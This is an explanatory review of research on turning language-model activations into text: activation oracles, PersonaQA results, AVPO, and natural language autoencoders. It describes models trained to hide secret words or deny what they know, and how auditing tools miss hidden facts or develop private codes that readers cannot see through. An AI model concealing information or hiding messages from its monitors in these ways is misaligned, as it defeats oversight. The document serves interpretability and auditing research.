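Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to test explainers on facts that aren't in the input text. It is a set of invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. The researchers trained a target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them. They then ran the model on questions that named a person, and asked an explainer for that person's attributes.

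PersonaQA comes in three versions. In the ordinary version the attributes fit the person's name, so someone with an Italian name might well like pizza. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random, and the Fantasy version uses invented names and invented attributes. The LatentQA explainer for Llama gave these shares of correct answers:

| Attribute | Ordinary | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
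| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Music | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% |

Guessing from names can account for part of the high score for country in the ordinary version. A text-only model that had learned nothing about these people named the right country 36% of the time. After shuffling, such guesses are usually wrong. The explainers scored higher when Li and colleagues compared their answers with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones the target had learned, because the explainers were reporting their own associations with the names.

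Patchscopes also scored zero on every Fantasy question. It did better on the shuffled version, with 24% on sport and 27% on board games, but it had more chances to be right. It produces a separate answer for each layer into which the activation is pasted, and it is marked correct if any answer contains the right word. With few common sports and board games to choose from, some of those answers will be right by luck.

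Li and colleagues then trained the explainer on the same Fantasy facts as the target, using a new set with at most ten possible answers per question. The two methods now scored between 15% and 47%, depending on the question. But when both models have learned a fact, a correct answer could come from either one. The researchers therefore also trained the explainer on the facts without training the target on them. An explainer that faithfully described this target should have scored zero, but the explainers still gave the Fantasy answers between 12% and 50% of the time. Some of these may have been lucky guesses from the short list of possible answers, but only the explainer had learned that list.

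### Secrets that activation oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues report more encouraging results. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. Each model had its own word. Karvonen's team demanded the word from each model, which gave a harmless reply, and passed the model's activations to an oracle that had been trained only on the original model, which had not learned any secret word. When asked for the secret word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading the models' internals.

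This is good evidence that the oracle reads something from the activations. As Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, an oracle without activations would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it couldn't be right more than one time in 20. The oracle also couldn't find the word by recovering the input text, because the word isn't in it.

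The oracles also answered correctly 97% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, when tested on models that had learned to assume a user's gender while denying that they knew it. On models that followed a coded instruction in their prompt without revealing it, the oracles recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading internals. Clever prompting of the model worked better than either method in that test.

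In the PersonaQA test, the only information about the person in the input was their name. Oracles for three openly available models found about 14% of the person's attributes, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 found 35%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of test. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt PersonaQA, because the original wasn't public, and used only the shuffled version. Li and colleagues found their zeros on the Fantasy version. Their LatentQA explainer averaged about 3.5% on the shuffled version, so the gap to explain is from 3.5% to 14%, or to 35% for Claude.

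The Fantasy version may also underestimate explainers. An oracle that has learned which direction in the activations corresponds to the word "cricket" can name cricket as anybody's favourite sport. But it has learned no such direction for an invented word, so it would have to work out the spelling. An explainer could therefore fail completely on Fantasy and still read facts expressed in words it has learned.

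The training data probably matters too. When Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the model Qwen3-8B only on the LatentQA questions, it did poorly on both PersonaQA and the guessing game, and adding other kinds of training data improved its results greatly. Li and colleagues used only the LatentQA data. They also averaged their results over layers 1 to 15, whereas the oracles read activations from halfway through the network. In separate tests, the oracles did much worse on activations from the first tenth of the layers.

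Both studies marked a reply correct if the right word appeared anywhere in it, though Karvonen and colleagues also accepted alternatives for about ten answers, such as "Catan" for "Settlers of Catan". A greater concern is that shuffling doesn't change how common each answer is. If ten of the 100 invented people liked football, an oracle that always answered "football" would score 10% on sport. Often only three to five people shared an answer, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

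Low scores may also be partly due to the target model. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, close to guessing. The facts may not have been firmly present in the activations. Similarly, probes that Li and colleagues trained on activations from their Fantasy model scored only 18% to 38%.

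I think the two sets of results are compatible. An explainer with broad training can recover some facts that only the target has learned, at least when the answer is a familiar word. When the activation doesn't determine the answer, the explainer uses what it learned in its own training, and the reader sees the same kind of fluent answer in both cases.

Anthropic, several of whose researchers worked on the oracles, describes a subtler version of this problem. A model may have noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could put the clues together and report that the model thinks the user is Irish. The user might in fact be Irish, so a test that only checks whether the oracle names the right nationality would count this false report about the model as a success.

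Outside these tests, the oracles have been less useful. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently gave false details when asked to be specific. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of text near the activation, which most of the training examples had taught the oracles to produce. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data to discourage such paraphrasing, partly by using text written by the target model. They report modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false details.

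### Telling good answers from bad ones

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if there were a way to tell which of its answers to believe. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence on the guessing game, with four oracles and 6,000 questions for each combination. A good measure should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

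Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle wrote 100 almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked better. If 15 of the 20 answers are "blue", the confidence is 75%. With this measure, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the oracle.

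Torrielli and colleagues got the best results by measuring the probability that the oracle gave to each of the 20 possible words, instead of using free text. One oracle's accuracy rose from 41% to 65% and another's from 22% to 59%. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 92% to 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were correct.

The improvement shows that an oracle's failures can be misleading, because it may have picked up the information but written something else. Most wrong answers in free text contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. With the list of candidates, it gave the right word in a third to a half of these cases.

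But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates. The choice of layer is another obstacle. One oracle's accuracy was 6% when Torrielli and colleagues took activations from halfway through the target model, and 41% when they took them from three quarters of the way through. They could tell which layer was better because they knew the secret words, which an auditor would not.

### A word that an oracle stops reporting

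Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse when trained on the model they were going to inspect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. The oracles were trained on the usual tasks, which did not ask for the hidden word.

When the copies of Qwen still gave hints about their hidden words, an oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the words 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word recovered them 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy that hid the same word only 35%. When the copies refused to discuss the word at all, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

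Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The oracle that had trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The oracles had therefore not become worse at detecting hidden words in general.

The oracles also still contained the information. A probe on a late layer could identify the hidden word even when the oracle's answer didn't contain it. Undoing the effects of oracle training in layers 18 to 23 made the hidden word more probable again, which suggests that training had changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer. One plausible reason is that the hidden word left the same trace in all the training activations, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

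The experiment covers only one model and five words, so nobody knows how common such blind spots are. But it is a serious warning for auditors, because facts that are always present in a model's activations, such as a hidden goal, may be the ones an oracle learns to ignore. Testing an oracle on other secrets wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, since these oracles could still read the other words quite well.

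### Recovering the text first

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or reasoned badly about what it read. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps with a method called AVPO. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the source text from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question. Another model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so anyone can read the reconstruction to see what the answers are based on.

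Training the inverter to copy the source text word by word did not beat the best earlier methods. Zhao and colleagues therefore had it produce eight reconstructions of each text, scored them, and trained it further to favour high-scoring reconstructions over low-scoring ones. In the standard version, 35% of the score depends on whether the reconstruction preserves the gist, 35% on whether it preserves details, and 30% on whether its names and numbers match the original. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this further training raised the average score on questions about the text from 0.39 to 0.62. On the same texts, an activation oracle scored 0.42 and a LatentQA explainer 0.48. The inverter was a smaller model from a different family, so reading this kind of information doesn't require a copy of the target.

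The difference in invented details was larger. Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on one-sentence summaries of patients' medical notes, which were unlike the training texts. The earlier methods gave a false name for 87% to 99% of the patients. AVPO did so for only 10%, because it usually left the name out. It gave the correct name for just 3%, so about three in four of the names it did give were wrong. The extra training also made over a third of its reconstructions of ordinary texts highly repetitive and lowered its accuracy about patients' sex from 96% to 70%, no better than without any activation.

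Li and colleagues showed that explainers can pass tests just by recovering the input. AVPO makes recovering the input an explicit goal, so a researcher who has the original text can check the output and find errors more easily. But the correct answers in these tests all come from the source text, so a high score measures how much of that text an activation retains, not what the target model added to it.

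### Training a model to explain itself

The questions in the experiments so far were about words and facts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about how a target model's internals work. They determined the correct answers in three ways, each based on an existing method for studying models.

They first trained an explainer to produce an existing written description of the texts that activate a sparse autoencoder feature, given only the feature's direction. The explainer also had to predict whether activation patching would change the target model's output, and to what. For example, a model will continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but may continue with "Italy" if a researcher pastes in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". Finally, they added hints to multiple-choice questions,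 as in the tests of chain of thought, and trained the explainer to predict the target's answer with the hint removed.

The table compares a model explaining itself, a different model trained on the same explanations, and a model with no such training. Feature scores measure similarity to the reference description out of 100. The other scores are the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

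| Question | Itself | Different model | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| What will this patch change? | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What will removing this hint change? | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Some reference answers are more reliable than others. Anyone can confirm an answer about patches or hints by running the target model again, but the feature descriptions come from an automatic procedure, and some are wrong. By one measure, the trained explainer's descriptions were slightly better than the reference descriptions at predicting when a feature would be active.

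Before training on tens of thousands of examples, the model almost never predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although about half of the hints in the test did affect it. Afterwards, it could answer questions about new features, patches and hints. Its answers described the model as it was before this training, because Li, Guo and colleagues kept the target fixed.

The researchers interpret the first column's lead as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. For the feature descriptions, the details suggest a more ordinary explanation. How well an explainer does seems to depend on whether it represents things in the same way as the target, and most other models don't do this as closely as the target itself. Two close relatives of the target, an earlier version of Llama and one trained to follow instructions, described its features as well as the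 target did. A much larger Llama scored only 63.9 at first, but 74.1 when the researchers started it with a mapping from the target's activations to its own.

In the hint test, the explainer receives only text and has to predict how the target would answer a question without the hint. Since the target is also Qwen, Qwen can work out what it would answer itself, while Llama has to learn Qwen's habits from examples. I don't think this advantage requires Qwen to observe its own computation. The patching result is better evidence that it does, since the explainer has to predict how a particular activation would affect the rest of the network, although shared representations would help there too.

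Li, Guo and colleagues see such explanations as a fast supplement to other methods. They say someone must still check an explanation by more rigorous means when much depends on it.

### Planting a concept while a model runs

Researchers can also plant a fact without training the model, by steering it towards a concept and asking whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what. They know the right answer because they chose the concept. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that language models can sometimes tell when someone is steering them and can describe the concept.

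A model can name the concept without having detected it. Steering a model towards the ocean makes it more likely to write about the ocean in reply to almost any question. It might then infer from its own words that something odd is going on. The criteria for introspection described earlier exclude reports that depend on the model's own text. A convincing test would therefore need cases where the model reports something unusual before mentioning the concept, as well as runs without steering to measure how often it makes such reports anyway.

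The procedure is much like the one used with an activation oracle, which also has to put into words a foreign direction added to its activations. The main difference is that researchers have trained the oracle for this task. On PersonaQA, that training raised accuracy from about 5% to 14%, which is consistent with an untrained model naming an added concept only some of the time.

### Tasks that a model learns but cannot describe

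An online post, *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, describes an attempt to plant procedures with several steps, which are much more complex than a single concept. The researchers trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to give correct answers to various tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them to explain their answers and the rules.

The researchers designed one task so that they could be fairly sure of an intermediate step. The model sees a table that gives each Greek letter a number, and another that gives each number a colour. If alpha is 9, beta is 4 and 5 is green, the right answer for alpha and beta is "green", because 9 minus 4 is 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time, so the model has to learn the rule from examples. The other tasks were sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles, and playing a small board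 game they had invented, in which a piece can capture only from certain squares.

The models got better at the tasks but generally could not explain what they were doing. For example, they made up rules for the board game that contradicted the moves they had learned to play. The exception was sorting, where the model could see its sorted list when it gave its reason, so the rule was easy to guess. In a variant of the table task that used addition, the model often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before training. Without that comparison, its correct answers would have looked like self-knowledge.

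Letting the models reason in writing didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained both models on the board game again, this time rewarding good moves and letting the models write any text before moving. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning was often incoherent, and neither could state the rules. gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them.

These models are small and very narrowly trained, and the chess training damaged their ability to discuss the game at all. A model that had learned the same tasks in more varied settings might explain them better. Li, Guo and colleagues also showed that models can learn to describe some of their internals when researchers supply correct descriptions to learn from.

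Nobody has such descriptions for most of what a model has learned. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* suggests training a model to explain its chess moves and having a second model check each explanation against the board. The second model could confirm that a move attacks the rook, but not that the first model chose the move for that reason. The post acknowledges this limitation and proposes testing whether the training also makes models better at reporting facts that researchers have planted.

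## Testing an explanation by rebuilding the activation from it

Researchers can test an explanation without a correct description to compare it with, because they have the activation itself. They can give the explanation to a second model, have it rebuild the activation from the text alone, and measure how close the result is to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe a way to train explainers on this test. They call the result a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and here the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English.

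### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer takes in one activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor takes in only that description and outputs an estimate of the activation. The verbalizer is given neither the text that the target was reading nor a question to answer. An activation oracle does get a question, and if asked whether the target thinks a user is Russian, it might take its answer from the question instead of the activation.

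The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token for that vector. The researchers scale the activation by a constant and put it in the placeholder's position. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, which is about two thirds of the way through in most of the Claude experiments. A final learned step converts the reconstructor's state at the last token into an estimate of the activation.

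An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of ordinary text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each passage a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus wrote that the title needed completing and that the story had moved on to a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer learns to write such summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Opus is given only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about the activation. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that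 this introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward the closer the match. The reconstructor trains at the same time to make its estimates more accurate. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, and AV and AR the verbalizer and reconstructor, both are reducing the loss

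$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where the researchers have scaled every activation to length one. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the writing it started with.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the description is true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

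### What the score measures

The researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Someone who ignored the descriptions and guessed the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

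The warm start alone usually reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

An NLA gets about half of its final score by imitating summaries whose author never saw an activation, so a good description of the input is enough to earn much of the score. A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a name or number that matters to the model's answer may account for much less than that.

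Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions became more informative as the score rose, using five tests in which they could predict some of what an activation should contain. Results improved for all three Claude models they tried, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers point out that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can be used to compare stages of training, but not to show that NLAs reveal anything beyond the input. They also took verbalizers from several stages of training and trained them to answer questions about activations. More reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did better than later ones.

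### Themes and details

A verbalizer could get a high FVE by hiding information in its word choice that only its reconstructor can decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but both changes remove information as well as altering the wording.

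A verbalizer could also score well without explaining anything by copying the input word for word. Verbalizers do sometimes quote the input, but their descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't fully reproduce the many training texts that were longer.

The more serious problem is confabulation. The researchers ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the descriptions' claims about each text and check them. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. But it also gives no reason to expect fewer false claims when the reconstruction score rises.

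Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly described the subject but also named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. Such errors are hard to notice without the original text because they fit its theme.

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Such repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmations would be, because neighbouring activations share much of their content and could lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake.

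The reconstructor might also help check individual claims, since a claim that doesn't match the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

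These checks all concern claims about the input, which anyone with the input can verify without an NLA. People want NLAs for claims about what the model suspects or plans, and the error rate for those claims is unknown. Like an activation oracle, a verbalizer could also draw a conclusion that the target had not drawn.

### Changing one claim at a time

A more precise version of the deletion test changes a single claim and leaves the rest of the description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this to 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For example, if a description placed a flood in Ohio, the edited version might place it in Oregon. If the reconstructor relied on the state, the edit should make its estimate worse.

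Dingeto measures the match by the cosine between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$, a number that is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average for mismatched pairs serves as a floor, which gives the score

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

The unedited descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Only 2.1% of the edits lowered the score by more than 0.05, while 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02 and 1.6% by more than 0.10.

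Paraphrasing the whole description kept 89% of the score, and masking its function words, such as "the" and "of", kept 85%. Masking its content words kept only 4%. The reconstruction evidently depends on what the description says the text is about, but few individual details make a measurable difference.

The 2% figure is approximate and a lower bound, because the test can miss real effects. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, a similar test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed effects at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, though a single detail may be harder to detect than a topic. Descriptions also tend to repeat information, so changing one mention may leave others intact. Careless editing can instead inflate the share. The first model Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote text around the claim as well, which raised the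 share roughly sevenfold. The model used for the final results made a clean edit 99.3% of the time.

A claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, so the audit doesn't show that 98% of the details are false. But many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained probes to recover facts from the same activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered about 6% of specific facts, compared with 18% for the gist. The verbalizer still writes specifics because the descriptions it learned from contained them.

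Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction didn't fix this. The verbalizer learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging sentences, but the audit of single claims showed no improvement. Having a judge choose the most truthful of five descriptions reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

### False words that help

A false word can also improve a reconstruction. To study this, Dingeto trained small models from scratch on 120,000 made-up stories whose contents were known exactly. Each story first names a character, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point between the two parts. It can't contain information about which activity or ending will follow, because the program that writes the stories chooses them at random.

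In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, and that she would go on to paint and find a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94. Replacing "Mia", the one correct detail, lowered the score by only 0.01. Replacing "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11, and "paint" by 0.14. The reconstructor was getting information from these three incorrect words, but not about markets, mirrors or painting.

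Dingeto calls this a private code. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, "paint" can come to stand for some other property of the activation. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto used another reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. True claims affected both reconstructors' estimates, but the code words affected the original reconstructor's estimates in 53% to 89% of cases and the independent one's in only 8% to 23%.

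Anthropic's paraphrase tests might miss a code of this kind. They change the wording and keep the meaning, so they can expose a code that depends on particular words or their order. But if "market" and all its paraphrases stand for the same hidden property, paraphrasing does not lower the score. An independent reconstructor is a better test because it could not have learned the code.

### Why no score can certify the meaning

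Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that this weakness applies to every reconstruction score, however high. The argument compares two hypothetical NLAs. The first describes conversations about trademarks and copyright correctly. The second is identical except that its verbalizer swaps the two words, and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation.

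| Subject of the conversation | First NLA writes | Second NLA writes | Match after rebuilding, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademarks | "trademarks" | "copyright" | 0.90 |
| Copyright | "copyright" | "trademarks" | 0.80 |

Both reconstructors end up working from the same text, so the two NLAs have the same score on every activation. But a person who reads the second NLA's descriptions will get the subject wrong every time.

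The general proof replaces the swap with any one-to-one relabelling of texts, $\sigma$. The new verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to whatever the old one would have written, and the new reconstructor undoes it:

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ \mathrm{AV})=\mathrm{AR}\circ \mathrm{AV}.$$

A reconstruction score depends only on the mapping from the original activation to the rebuilt one, which $\sigma$ leaves unchanged. But a reader learns from the text produced in between, so no threshold on the score can guarantee that the reader will learn anything true.

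The proof shows that such NLAs are possible, but not that training produces them. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability might still be correlated among the NLAs people train. Starting training from English summaries presumably makes a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely.

But an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Denamganaï describes, shows how much the explanations depend on that start. Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start, which used ordinary descriptions for one and implausible claims for the other. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the implausible one 0.68. A language model judged 21% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible before reinforcement learning and 7.6% after. For the implausible NLA, the share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

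The fall from 21% contrasts with the flat rate of false claims that Anthropic reported. The two teams used different models and judges, and a plausible claim may still be false, but better reconstruction did not make the claims more reliable in either case. Zhang and Turner's result also makes it hard to attribute the sensible tone of ordinary NLA descriptions to reconstruction. That tone seems to come largely from the summaries the NLAs first imitated.

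### The right conversation and the wrong account

Even if the score can't show that a description is true, the description might still help a reader. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on 96 and 93 real chatbot conversations, respectively. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the genre, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote false versions of each account, up to eight with one claim changed and up to eight with two changed. For example, an account of a user creating a "reality-shifting" adventure had a false version in which the adventure involved time travel.

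Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the NLA's description and picked the account that it supported. A judge can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because the rivals are edited copies and may sound less natural. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with the description of a different conversation. If $A$ is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account, counting ties as half, and $A_0$ is the share with the wrong description, the gain from the evidence is

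$$\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

The judge scored 0.615 with Qwen's descriptions and 0.563 with mismatched ones, a gain of 12%. The gain with Gemma's descriptions was 26%. When the judge saw the conversation instead, the gain was 99.7% for Qwen and essentially the same for Gemma. This high score is partly due to the test's design, because Denamganaï had kept only rivals that another judge with access to the conversation rejected. Still, the gap between using the descriptions and using the conversation is very large, and it remained when the true accounts were reworded.

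The descriptions did much better when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, and the judge then gained 73% with Qwen's descriptions. A summary of the subject is enough for this task. Denamganaï cites two earlier posts that support this reading. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip worked. Audrey Anurin concluded that the released NLAs largely summarize their input.

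Denamganaï attributes the difference to training. An NLA's reward depends on one activation at a time, so the verbalizer never has to write a description that rules out similar but false alternatives. A description can therefore match its activation well and still be compatible with most of those false alternatives.

Private codes were not the main cause. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own at comparing Qwen's descriptions with the candidate accounts. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's when the accounts kept their original wording, so Gemma's descriptions and reconstructor may share some conventions that other models' reconstructors don't pick up. Neither reconstructor could reliably tell true accounts from false ones after rewording.

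The activations given to the verbalizer may have lacked some of the missing detail. They came from a single token near the end of each conversation, and a general-purpose probe on the same activations gained only 17%. That would explain why a description left details out, but not why it included invented ones. When an activation oracle's answers to one general request replaced the descriptions, the gain was 19% for Gemma, though the oracle had not been trained on that kind of question.

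### A hint that the description leaves out

NLAs would be most valuable if they revealed something about the model's processing that can't be determined from the conversation. Denamganaï tested them on one such fact, using hints like those in the chain-of-thought studies.

Suppose Qwen answers B to a multiple-choice question without a hint. If it switches to D when told that a Stanford professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. If it is told that the professor favours B and still answers B, the hint changed nothing. In both cases the conversation contains a hint followed by the answer it suggested. The judges could tell these cases apart only by seeing Qwen's answer without the hint, which Denamganaï withheld.

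The activation just before the answer did contain information about the cause. On general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on such cases ranked an activation where the hint had mattered above one where it hadn't 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the figures were 72% and 76%. Yet none of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due.

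A judge who knows the right answers could guess that a hint mattered whenever it pointed to a wrong answer. Denamganaï therefore also scored questions on which every hint was wrong. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% on those questions or on the full set.

The comparison favours the probe in some ways. Denamganaï trained it for this one question and chose the token where it worked best, while the verbalizer had to summarize everything in a few hundred words. Descriptions of other tokens might mention the hint. But an auditor who didn't already suspect the hint would have no reason to train the probe, and nothing in these descriptions would make them suspect it.

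NLAs do better at naming intermediate steps. In work that Denamganaï also describes, Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and colleagues tested whether NLAs could recover concepts that a model needs but doesn't write. For example, to complete "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", Qwen3.6-27B presumably has to represent iron before it writes "Fe". Blank and colleagues kept only questions that the model could usually answer without a chain of thought, and where neither the prompt nor the answer named the intermediate concept. NLAs recovered much of this content, but nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted, so they put little trust in the claims they could not check.

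They had chosen many of the tasks because a person could work out the intermediate concept from the prompt. That also made a language model that read only the prompt a strong competitor, and a verbalizer that recovered the prompt could infer "iron" in the same way. The results also fit a simpler pattern. The warm-start summaries emphasize what the text is about and the next word, and iron is close to both, unlike the influence of a hint.

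### Words that appear anyway

A description containing the right word is good evidence only if that word was otherwise unlikely to appear. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, controlled for this in a study of what fine-tuning changes in a model. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the difference to the original model's verbalizer.

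Most of the fine-tuned models played the guessing game described earlier, each with its own secret word. On neutral prompts, the descriptions contained most of the secret words, at least at some tokens. The researchers counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the word, so a verbalizer that mentioned many common nouns could succeed by luck. They therefore counted how often each model's descriptions contained the other models' words. Most secret words appeared far more often in descriptions of the model they belonged to. But "book" appeared often for every model, as did "song" to a lesser extent, so finding those two words proved little.

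The researchers then trained the verbalizer further by rewarding it for naming the secret. This might only have taught it to write more nouns, so the same control was useful here. On seven models it had not trained on, Qwen's verbalizer went from naming the right word 9.2% of the time to 35.8%, while the rates for the other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the improvement was specific to the activations. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate of naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

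Another test used word analogies. The researchers took the activation for a word such as "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across four open models, the description named the target 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Two results count against the possibility that the verbalizer produced "queen" just because "king" or "woman" was present. Descriptions that mentioned neither word named the target even more often, 91% to 95% of the time. And in analogies where the activation for "woman", or its equivalent, never produced the target by itself, the combined activation still did so 77% to 82% of the time.

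These results are the clearest signs that verbalizers respond to what an activation represents, since the target word was not in any of the inputs. They apply to the activation at the word itself; at later tokens, the smaller models' success depended partly on the added word. The results also cover only single familiar words, and the researchers did not check whether everything else in the descriptions was true.

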